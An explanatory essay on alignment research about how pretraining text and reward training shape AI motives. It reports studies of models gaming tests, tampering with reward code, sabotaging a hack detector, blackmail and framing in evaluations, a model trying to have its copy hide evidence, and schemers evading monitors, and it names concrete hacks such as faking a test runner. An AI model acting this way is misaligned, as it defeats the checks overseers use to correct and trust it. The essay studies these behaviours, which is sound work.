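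Bayes' rule helps to explain why so few examples have so much influence. Suppose reading about the charter leaves the odds at a million to one that a dispatcher follows it, and each conflicting example is 1.1 times as likely if the dispatcher wants profit. After 164 examples, the odds have shifted by a factor of

1.1¹⁶⁴ ≈ 6,000,000

which makes profit the likelier motive. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so they don't help the charter. A neural network does not calculate in exactly this way, but it faces the same imbalance of evidence.

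The altered models still recited the charter and said they preferred following rules to making a profit, but their actions no longer matched. They also followed the charter less as its preferred crew became more expensive, while models without the conflicting examples followed it at every price tested. That decline doesn't by itself show a lack of concern, since Batson's empathic participants also tended to leave when the shocks were clearly painful. A complete reversal after 164 examples is harder to reconcile with a firmly held concern. If Byrnes is right, innate circuits keep renewing people's dislike of others' suffering, whereas nothing comparable renews what a model learned from text.

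Text alone also had a limited effect. When the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never read about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The experiment covers one fictional job, and most conditions had only one training run.

### Bad advice and the character behind it

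Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AIs should enslave humans. The wider change did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code to use in a class.

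This makes sense if models choose among characters, because someone who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious in other ways, while a teacher who supplies them on request is not. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found supporting evidence later that year. A pattern of internal activity that drove the change was also strong when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore the model's usual behaviour.

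In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to use text to prevent the change. They invented a marker for a "quarantine" mode and trained a model with 120 billion weights on 300 million tokens of text about AIs that misbehave in this mode but behave well outside it. Then they trained it on 18,447 conversations full of risky financial, medical and sporting advice, with the marker present. With the marker removed, the model gave misaligned responses on 17 percent of broader tests, compared with 41 percent for a model that had not been trained on the text about the mode.

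This resembles blocking in Kamin's rats, because the quarantine mode already explains the bad advice and leaves less reason to attribute it to the assistant's character. But the protection did not carry over robustly to models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and prompts similar to those used in training could bring the bad behaviour back. Simply telling the model during training that it was an assistant that gives harmful advice worked at least as well overall. Tice and colleagues also found that their good stories did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

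A few thousand examples can undo a model's apparent concern, and a few hundred can restore it. A person's character seldom changes so quickly. The model's good conduct seems to belong to a role that it can stop playing.

### Would a perfect imitator be safe?

A model could be safe without caring about anyone. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who had warned that advanced reward learners would seize control of their reward, are much less worried about programs that only imitate people. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue roughly as follows:

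1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction.
2. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from any human.
3. A sufficiently advanced imitator would be hard to tell apart from a human.
4. Such an imitator would therefore very probably not cause human extinction.

The conclusion is narrow, because it would hold even for an imitator that cared about nothing, and it would allow one that copied a fraudster to commit fraud. The argument also assumes that people produced all the behaviour the program learns from, and that the imitation stays accurate in new situations. Current chatbots don't meet the first condition, because developers train them further by reward. Byrnes gives reasons to doubt the second, including that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats and that users can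 easily trick models into breaking their rules.

Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter discuss involve a part of the program that pursues its own goals. The best-known version extends an argument Evan Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019. Suppose training happens to produce a planner inside the network. The planner works out that it is in training and that any departure from human behaviour would lead the training algorithm to change it. It therefore imitates people perfectly until training ends and then pursues its own goal. Since it makes no mistakes in training, its loss is the same as an honest imitator's.

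Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing in training would teach the planner that it runs on a computer that persists after its current calculation. The planner is useful only for helping with the next prediction, so a much simpler picture of its situation would do. They also doubt that it could protect itself from change. While it waits, it only approves the output of whatever part of the network imitates people, which a component that did nothing could do equally well. Further training should gradually remove the planner or put its weights to better use. They concede that this second reply depends on how the network is built.

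Another objection, adapted from a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, is that a model might infer that it is a character in a tale about an AI that takes over the world, and act accordingly. Geodesic's experiment makes this more plausible, since its models did behave somewhat like the AIs described in their training data. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of their stories would contain no working plan. That answer eases the worry about extinction, but not about smaller crimes such as blackmail, which many authors do understand.

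### Leaving the text behind

Byrnes agrees that imitators of people are not ruthless by default. When people write something kind, it is rarely the first step of a plot, so a model that copies them will usually stay kind when the situation changes. He pictures a pretrained model's behaviour as a pie chart. A large slice is nice and stays nice, a small slice is nice until there is a chance for betrayal, and another slice is grumpy or incoherent. Training on human ratings removes most of the last slice. But raters can't tell the two nice slices apart, so the high ratio of lasting to conditional niceness comes entirely from human text.

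Byrnes doesn't expect this to last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that if models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far beyond what people already know, and some other kind of AI will. He argues that developers can take models far beyond human knowledge only by having them search for whatever actions bring about a desired result. He thinks such a search is ruthless unless someone has found a way to make it otherwise.

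Byrnes imagines sealing millions of models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented language, science and industry. To do the same, the models would have to keep some new ideas and discard others. He thinks only success in achieving goals could guide that choice reliably for so long, and that the influence of human text would gradually fade. If each century of discoveries replaced a tenth of what guided the models, about 12 percent of the original influence would remain after 20 centuries.

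A reader objected that people in the box would also judge ideas by their results, but their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless, and that a good enough imitator should be able to do what they do. Byrnes replied that models imitate what people know better than how people learn. In his view, a model can write like Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but he doesn't think it can imitate Joe's learning in a way that would work for a new subject.

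The reader thought models might also learn this process through imitation, or could gain it from better memory and some reward training. If so, the models in the box might use the human-like values they already had to choose new ideas, much as Byrnes's planner uses its present values to judge the wire. Human influence would then fade only if the models failed to notice or prevent it. The reader still expected developers to build ruthless systems by accident unless they were very careful or very lucky.

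Geodesic is working on a version of this reply. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the researchers use a simple model to study how a model's starting point affects what heavy reward training does to it. One of their themes is that behaviours that start out common tend to become more so. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 20 percent of attempts, cheats successfully in 5 percent and fails in the rest, and both kinds of success earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25. A simple policy-gradient method raises the score behind each behaviour by

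probability of the behaviour × (its reward − average reward)

Honest work gains 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 and cheating gains 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375, so honest work extends its lead. But if honest work earned a reward of only 0.2, the average reward would be 0.09. Honest work would gain 0.022 and cheating 0.0455, and the lead would shrink. A human-like start can therefore grow stronger when good and bad methods earn the same reward, but it may not last when bad methods earn more.

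Reward can also favour the good methods directly. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas covered in training.

### Moral ideas as a value function

An agent that learns purely from reward doesn't start with human-like concerns, but a designer could try to supply them. One proposal is to distil the moral ideas of human culture into the agent's value function. A language model trained on people's laws, novels and arguments could score descriptions of situations by how good people would consider them. The designer would train the value function to reproduce these scores before the agent began to act. The agent would then rate a betrayal or the neglect of a child as bad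 without first having to learn this from its own rewards.

However, reward would continue to correct the value function. If returning a lost wallet earned no reward, each wallet the agent returned would lower the distilled value of doing so, and the agent would gradually unlearn its morals.

A designer could prevent this by fixing the distilled values permanently. The agent would then resemble Dewey's, which judges every future by a utility function it was given, and any mistakes in the values would also be permanent. The designer could instead put the scores into the reward function, so that good deeds continued to bring reward. A capable planner would then look for whatever scored highest, which might be a situation that sounds good when described but isn't. Byrnes expects a planner to turn "it's good if the human is happy" into a reason to drug the human.

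Human culture also contains conflicting moral ideas, so someone would have to decide how much weight to give each one. The scores apply to descriptions, but the agent acts on what it sees and hears, so it would need to recognise a neglected child through a camera as well as in a sentence. It would also need to keep caring about the child rather than the description.

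## Language models trained further by reward

After pretraining, developers train language models by reward on problems with checkable answers. In a typical coding exercise, the model writes several programs for a problem, and a grader runs tests on each one. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. Nobody shows the model how a person would solve the problem, so it may find ways to pass that a careful programmer would never use, such as reading the expected answers from the test file and printing them.

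When a language model is trained by reward to write programs, a working program, a passed test and a high reward normally occur together, so the model might come to want any of them. It might also keep acting like the helpful character it learned from human text, with the reward only making it more skilful. When a model cheats on a test, the test passes but the program doesn't work, so the model evidently didn't put the working program first. The cheating doesn't show whether it wanted the passed test, the reward or something else.

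### Motives that earn the same reward

The behavioural selection model is a simple account of which motives survive training. It assumes that training strengthens whatever pattern of thought led to highly rewarded actions. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by an author of the original proposal, describes three kinds of AI that could do equally well in training:

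- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or wants to be what training selects.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal. It earns reward so that it will still have influence after training, when it can pursue that goal.
- A kludge has a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as making tests pass and telling users what they like to hear.

A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge would all cheat on a test whenever cheating increased their reward, and training can't distinguish them because the reward depends only on what they do. After training, they could behave very differently. A fitness-seeker would have a reason to take over its own grader if it got the chance. A schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it. A kludge would have no particular reason to do either, and according to the follow-up, it is unlikely to carry out an unprecedented plan competently.

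Only the fitness-seeker fits the commenter's prediction that reward-trained agents end up caring about reward. A schemer may care a great deal about the world, although people might hate what it wants. Even a kludge that likes to see tests pass wants something outside its own reward signal. So a model's cheating is not in itself evidence that concern for the real world must be inherited.

The follow-up also admits that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection, through which an AI might change its own motives. This could matter more than selection. The author adds that culture explains much of what people want, and expects it to do the same for AIs once they can remember, communicate and stay coherent for long enough.

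### Why varied training could favour thinking about reward

A 2026 essay, *Physics of RL*, uses this approach to ask when training would produce a model that habitually reasons about getting reward. It refers to cases where such reasoning has already emerged without anyone intending it. The essay sorts each of the model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Each training environment, such as a set of coding problems with its own grader, then has three main quantities:

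- p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward and acts accordingly.
- S is the average reward those attempts earn.
- L is the average reward of the other attempts, in which the model relies on habits suited to that environment.

The model's expected reward is

p × S + (1 − p) × L

If S is larger than L, training increases p. But L also rises as the model practises, and once the local habits are good enough, reasoning about reward no longer gives an advantage. In a single environment, reward-seeking therefore prevails only if it starts with an advantage and the local habits improve slowly, or if the model gets better at reward-seeking very quickly.

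Training in more environments can change the result, because some lessons carry over between them. Asking what the grader will check may help with coding, mathematics and customer service, while a trick for sorting lists helps with few other tasks. Reward-seeking then improves with practice in every environment, including those where narrower habits are of no use and so don't improve.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Under a standard policy-gradient rule, each update raises the log-odds of reward-seeking by

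learning rate × p(1 − p) × (S − L)

While p is small, this lowers 1/p by about the learning rate times S − L. Suppose these reductions add up to 10 in one environment before the local habits catch up. A model that starts by reasoning about reward in 1 of 1,000 attempts will then do so in only 1 of 990. If this way of reasoning carries over fully between environments and the local habits don't carry over at all, 50 environments will reduce 1/p by 500, and the model will reason about reward in 1 of 500 attempts.

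| Number of environments | Share after training, from 1 in 1,000 | Share after training, from 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 9,990 |
| 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 90 | about 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 110 | nearly all attempts | 1 in 8,900 |
| 1,100 | nearly all attempts | nearly all attempts |

The change comes at about 100 environments for the model that starts at 1 in 1,000, and at about 1,000 for the one that starts at 1 in 10,000. A starting share ten times smaller requires ten times as many environments. On a log-log graph, the boundary between the two outcomes is a straight line.

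*Physics of RL* also finds a nearly straight boundary, including in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differ in difficulty and in how much they resemble one another. The author adjusted the simulations to make them comparable, so the slope of the line is meaningful, but the number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over means little.

The result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the local habits do. It also assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that training uses all environments at once, and that practice with local habits doesn't improve the reward-seeking attempts. Dropping this last assumption would, the author thinks, make reward-seeking even more likely. The author presents the scaling law as a hypothesis and suggests testing it by creating language models with known advantages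 from reward-seeking and checking whether training changes them as predicted.

Readers raised two good objections. One pointed out that some skills, such as arithmetic, are useful everywhere but have nothing to do with reward. Trying to do what the user wants could be another such skill, and varied training might strengthen it instead of reasoning about reward. Another reader thought the model should include the resources each skill requires. If reasoning about reward works only in combination with good local habits, improving the habits alone might be more effective.

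The essay also uses "reward-seeking" broadly, to cover a model that wants reward for its own sake, one that wants it as a means to something else, and even one that considers what a good grader would reward and behaves well as a result. A reader argued that the essay conflated whether a model plans ahead with whether it treats its grader as something it can interfere with. An agent could plan skillfully to raise its user's step count and never consider rewriting the reward. So if the scaling law holds, it predicts that varied training would strengthen a habit of thought, but it leaves open the motive behind that habit.

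### How long a good start lasts

In Geodesic's toy model of reward training, honest work's lead over cheating can grow for a while, but it may not last if cheating earns more reward. In one example, a model can honestly solve 80 percent of its tasks and a hack always works, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and hacks earn 1.

Suppose the model begins with honest attempts that earn this average 10 percent of the time, hacks 1 percent of the time and fails in the rest. The average reward is 0.09. By the same update rule as before, the scores behind the two strategies change by:

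honest work: 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.09) = 0.071

hacking: 0.01 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.009

At first, honest work pulls further ahead simply because the model does it more often. But suppose training continues until the model works honestly 95 percent of the time and hacks in the other 5 percent. The average reward is now 0.81:

honest work: 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.81) = −0.0095

hacking: 0.05 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.0095

Now training weakens honest work and strengthens hacking. In the idealised version of this model, the strategy with the highest reward always dominates eventually. With a limited number of attempts, an early run of successful hacks can also push the language model towards cheating sooner than expected from the averages.

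The starting point has a more lasting influence when different motives earn the same reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, a model can do a training task well from a motive that also leads to good behaviour elsewhere, or from one that leads to bad behaviour in new situations. Whichever motive is more common at the start tends to prevail, and the training records look the same either way. If language models behave similarly, what they inherit from human text could determine why they do a task well, but wouldn't stop them from learning to cheat wherever cheating earns more reward. Geodesic says its toy models don't prove this.

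### From flattery to sabotage

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether small dishonesties could lead a model to tamper with its reward. They trained a model in a series of environments where it could earn reward by, for example, flattering users or altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Then they gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model without the earlier training never rewrote the code in 100,000 attempts. This was an early sign that a model could go from gaming a task to interfering with its reward, although this was rare and the setting was artificial.

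In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat in coding environments taken from the company's own training also misbehaved more broadly. They had described several ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran, in the model's instructions or in documents it was trained on. After the model learned to use these tricks, the researchers evaluated it on tasks unrelated to the coding exercises. It cooperated with malicious people, pretended to share its developers' aims and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts.

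Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still hacked nearly all the time. The rewarded actions were much the same with and without the instruction, so the spread of misconduct must have depended on what the hacking meant in context.

The persona selection model (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) can explain this in much the same way as it explained the insecure code. On this account, cheating strengthens a dishonest character only when it is forbidden. This would also explain why the misconduct spread to situations where it brought no reward. A character who dislikes being watched would have a reason to sabotage a safety tool, while a model that cared only about its score would have no obvious reason to do so.

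### Repeating the experiment on open models

Other researchers couldn't inspect Anthropic's models or training environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models of various sizes. They trained the models on competitive programming problems with three known hacks. In one version, the instructions described the hacks but told the model not to use them. In another, the model had already been trained on roughly 70,000 invented documents that mentioned the hacks.

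All four models learned to hack when the instructions described how, but only two did when they had just the documents. Misconduct beyond hacking was much less consistent. Among the runs with instructions, the four most misaligned that the researchers list misbehaved in 4 to 6.4 percent of tests overall. Among the runs with documents, those that learned to hack misbehaved in 5.7 to 12.8 percent. Much of this misconduct came from a single test, in which the model works for a trading firm and can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. One small model framed the colleague 65 percent of the time. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reward training, so hacking can't explain all the misconduct.

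Golechha and colleagues also trained one model with six different instructions about hacking. The instructions that permitted or encouraged hacking seemed to produce the most misconduct, the opposite of Anthropic's result. A commenter on their report doubted whether this meant much, and the person who replied agreed that it was hard to tell because the rates were low and the margins of error were wide.

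Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B, another open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, and described the hacks in its instructions. They then measured misconduct on ten scales, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that could monitor its thoughts. In five training runs, models that learned to hack averaged between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had been told hacking was acceptable scored about as low as models that never learned to hack.

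Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents could provide the same protection in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Afterwards, the model spoke well of hacking and defended that view when challenged. But once it had learned to hack, its misconduct scores in four runs were between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than in any of the five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance that the four highest scores would all come from the runs with documents would be 1 in 126.

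In another experiment, Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. This time the documents had the intended effect, and after learning to hack, the model gave more consequence-based answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that training on documents can create a new association more easily than it can replace one already present in the enormous amount of text a model has been trained on. They tested only one model and one kind of environment, and more documents might have worked better.

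This matters for attempts to give a model good values before reward training starts. A model can be given text that describes an action as harmless and repeat that view convincingly, yet its character can still get worse when reward leads it to take that action. Asking the model about its beliefs would not have predicted this change.

A change in instructions can also nearly eliminate the hacking itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes small models that could pass an arithmetic test by tampering with the file that checked their answers. During training, their instructions pointed to the loophole, and they used it nearly every time. When the researchers removed that part of the instructions, the models almost stopped hacking. If they had a settled desire for reward, they should have kept hacking, since the loophole was still there. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common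 remedies can hide wider misconduct, which then appears only when something in the context triggers it, so good behaviour under ordinary instructions doesn't guarantee that a model has lost the tendency.

### Many tricks without a general drive

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, looked for a general drive towards reward by training two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in many different coding environments. They didn't tell the models about any hacks, and they tried to prevent a single trick from working everywhere, so that a model would have to examine each task to find its weak point.

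Both models learned to hack reliably. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a fake that always reported success. Both models also cheated more often than before in unfamiliar environments, including a chess program they could manipulate instead of beating. But neither misbehaved more on a wide range of other tests. Yudelson and Ivanov then told a model that hacking was profoundly unsafe and unacceptable while continuing to reward it for hacking. The model briefly hacked less, then went back to hacking, but its other behavior didn't get worse.

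The models often gave up when their first idea failed, whereas a general desire for reward should have made them look for it wherever it was available. In a maze task, they could have searched the computer for the file that calculated their score and exploited it. They seldom looked, but they exploited the file the few times they found it. In a guessing game, they rarely explored enough to find the most rewarding action, although they took it once they had found it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight inclination to use them.

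This looks more like a kludge than a fitness-seeker. It is also hard to reconcile with *Physics of RL*, which suggests that varied training should favour a general drive, since such a drive would have earned more reward. The result doesn't refute the essay, because nearly all the environments involved software and may not have been varied enough. The training may also have been too short, and a small penalty for long answers could have discouraged the models from searching for new tricks.

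The absence of wider misconduct is harder to explain. Both models were capable of it, since they became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on examples of insecure code. In some of their experiments, Anthropic and the UK institute used documents about reward hacking, which may lead a model to associate hacking with a certain kind of character. A model that discovers hacks on its own may never form that association. But instructions alone were enough to produce wider misconduct in Jose and Stastny's model, so documents can't be the whole explanation.

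### Eleven hours or more than 270

Cheating now makes it difficult to measure what the most capable models can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR bases this estimate on over 100 coding tasks, from a few minutes to about a day long.

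In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on these tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its preliminary submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on what METR does with such attempts:

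| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It evaluated the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

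These results show that the model's behaviour often fitted the scorer better than it fitted the task. In August 2026, METR similarly judged that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had mainly been trying to understand how the scorer worked. But a model might study a scorer because it wants reward, because it has learned that tasks go better that way, or because it takes a high score to be what the user asked for.

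### Separating the score from the task

Researchers could test whether a model cares about its task by creating situations that separate success at the task from the score. Suppose a model submits a program, receives full marks and is told that grading has ended. It then notices an error that will delete a customer's files. The model has a reason to mention the error if it cares about the program working, but not if it cares only about the score. As in the choice about the rabbit, the expected reward is the same either way.

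The test would have the same weaknesses as other tests of a model's concern. A model might suspect that somebody was still watching, or mention the error only because it was playing a conscientious character.

Showing that a model wants reward for its own sake would be harder still. A schemer seeks reward to protect its influence, so it should lose interest if it becomes convinced that its score will affect neither its training nor its use. If a model with the same conviction still went out of its way to raise its score, that would be the best evidence for the commenter's prediction. None of the experiments described here gave models a chance to raise a score with no further consequences. The models in Yudelson and Ivanov's tests did not search for easy rewards, which is evidence against a strong general desire for reward, but they may have been too limited to pursue it well.

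Golechha and colleagues found a hint that one of their models was treating the situation as a test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave well. The effects were small, and the researchers tried this on only two models. A model that behaves better when it expects an evaluation could be seeking a good score, avoiding correction or playing the part of someone being tested.

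### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that powerful agents built on reward learning and search will by default have no concern for anyone. He thinks an AI could find the actions needed to build a company over several years, or to invent a new science, only through imitation or search. He expects developers to turn to search once imitation has reached its limits. An AI that searches for actions that get results will use whatever works, including lies and force, unless its aims count against them.

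Search can also find a way around a rule that seems to forbid bad behaviour. If an AI loses reward whenever someone catches it lying, an effective search will find lies that nobody catches. An old experiment with noughts and crosses on an unlimited board gives a harmless example of search straying far from what its designer meant. An evolutionary algorithm produced a player that won by choosing moves so far away that the opposing program ran out of memory and crashed.

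Byrnes's conclusion doesn't require an agent to want reward. An agent could care about something real and still be ruthless, like the one that forces its user to exercise. Turner's observation that a trained agent doesn't necessarily pursue reward therefore doesn't resolve Byrnes's worry, which is that the agent won't care about people, whatever else it wants. Byrnes thinks innate social drives keep people from being this ruthless, and that nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent into an AI's reward function.

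Experiments on language models only partly support this argument. Reward training has taught models to exploit graders without being asked, as Byrnes would predict. But the models in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment didn't become generally callous, and in Anthropic's experiment a change of wording prevented most of the wider misconduct. Byrnes can reply that these models still get most of their abilities and manners from human text. One reader objected that reward makes up a growing share of training, so research that found pretraining mattered most may soon be out of date.

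The most optimistic reader accepted that future models will pursue results, but disputed that they must become ruthless. Developers could train a model to have a good character at the start and keep reinforcing that character as the model learns, so that its influence doesn't fade. The reader thought this had a more than 50 percent chance of producing AIs as good-natured as a decent scientist or entrepreneur, but was less confident about superintelligence.

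The same reader doubted that imitation and search are the only ways to learn. People learn a great deal from being surprised, without copying anyone or pursuing a goal. Like the reader who discussed the sealed box with Byrnes, this one thought a model's existing values could guide what it learns. Someone expanding a charity may notice that the expansion is harming the people it was supposed to help, and change course. A model could check itself in the same way, and each check would help keep its values in place.

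Byrnes answers, as he did about the models in the box, that over centuries of learning only success could be a reliable test of which new ideas to keep. If the model instead chose ideas by its own values, a slight change in those values would also alter how it judges the next change. Regular character training could correct this drift, but somebody or something would have to judge the model's character, and the model could learn to satisfy the judge.

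Geodesic's example gives a rough idea of how many hacks the judge would have to catch. Honest work earns 0.8 on average, an undetected hack earns 1, and a detected hack earns nothing, so training favours honest work only if the judge catches more than 20 percent of hacks. If it catches 30 percent, hacking earns 0.7 on average. If the model learns to hide its hacks so well that the judge catches only 10 percent, hacking earns 0.9 and training favours it again.

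A judge can't tell how many hacks it has missed just by counting those it has caught. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as somewhat reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring had at least detected misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR says it could become more worried if future models appear to misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.
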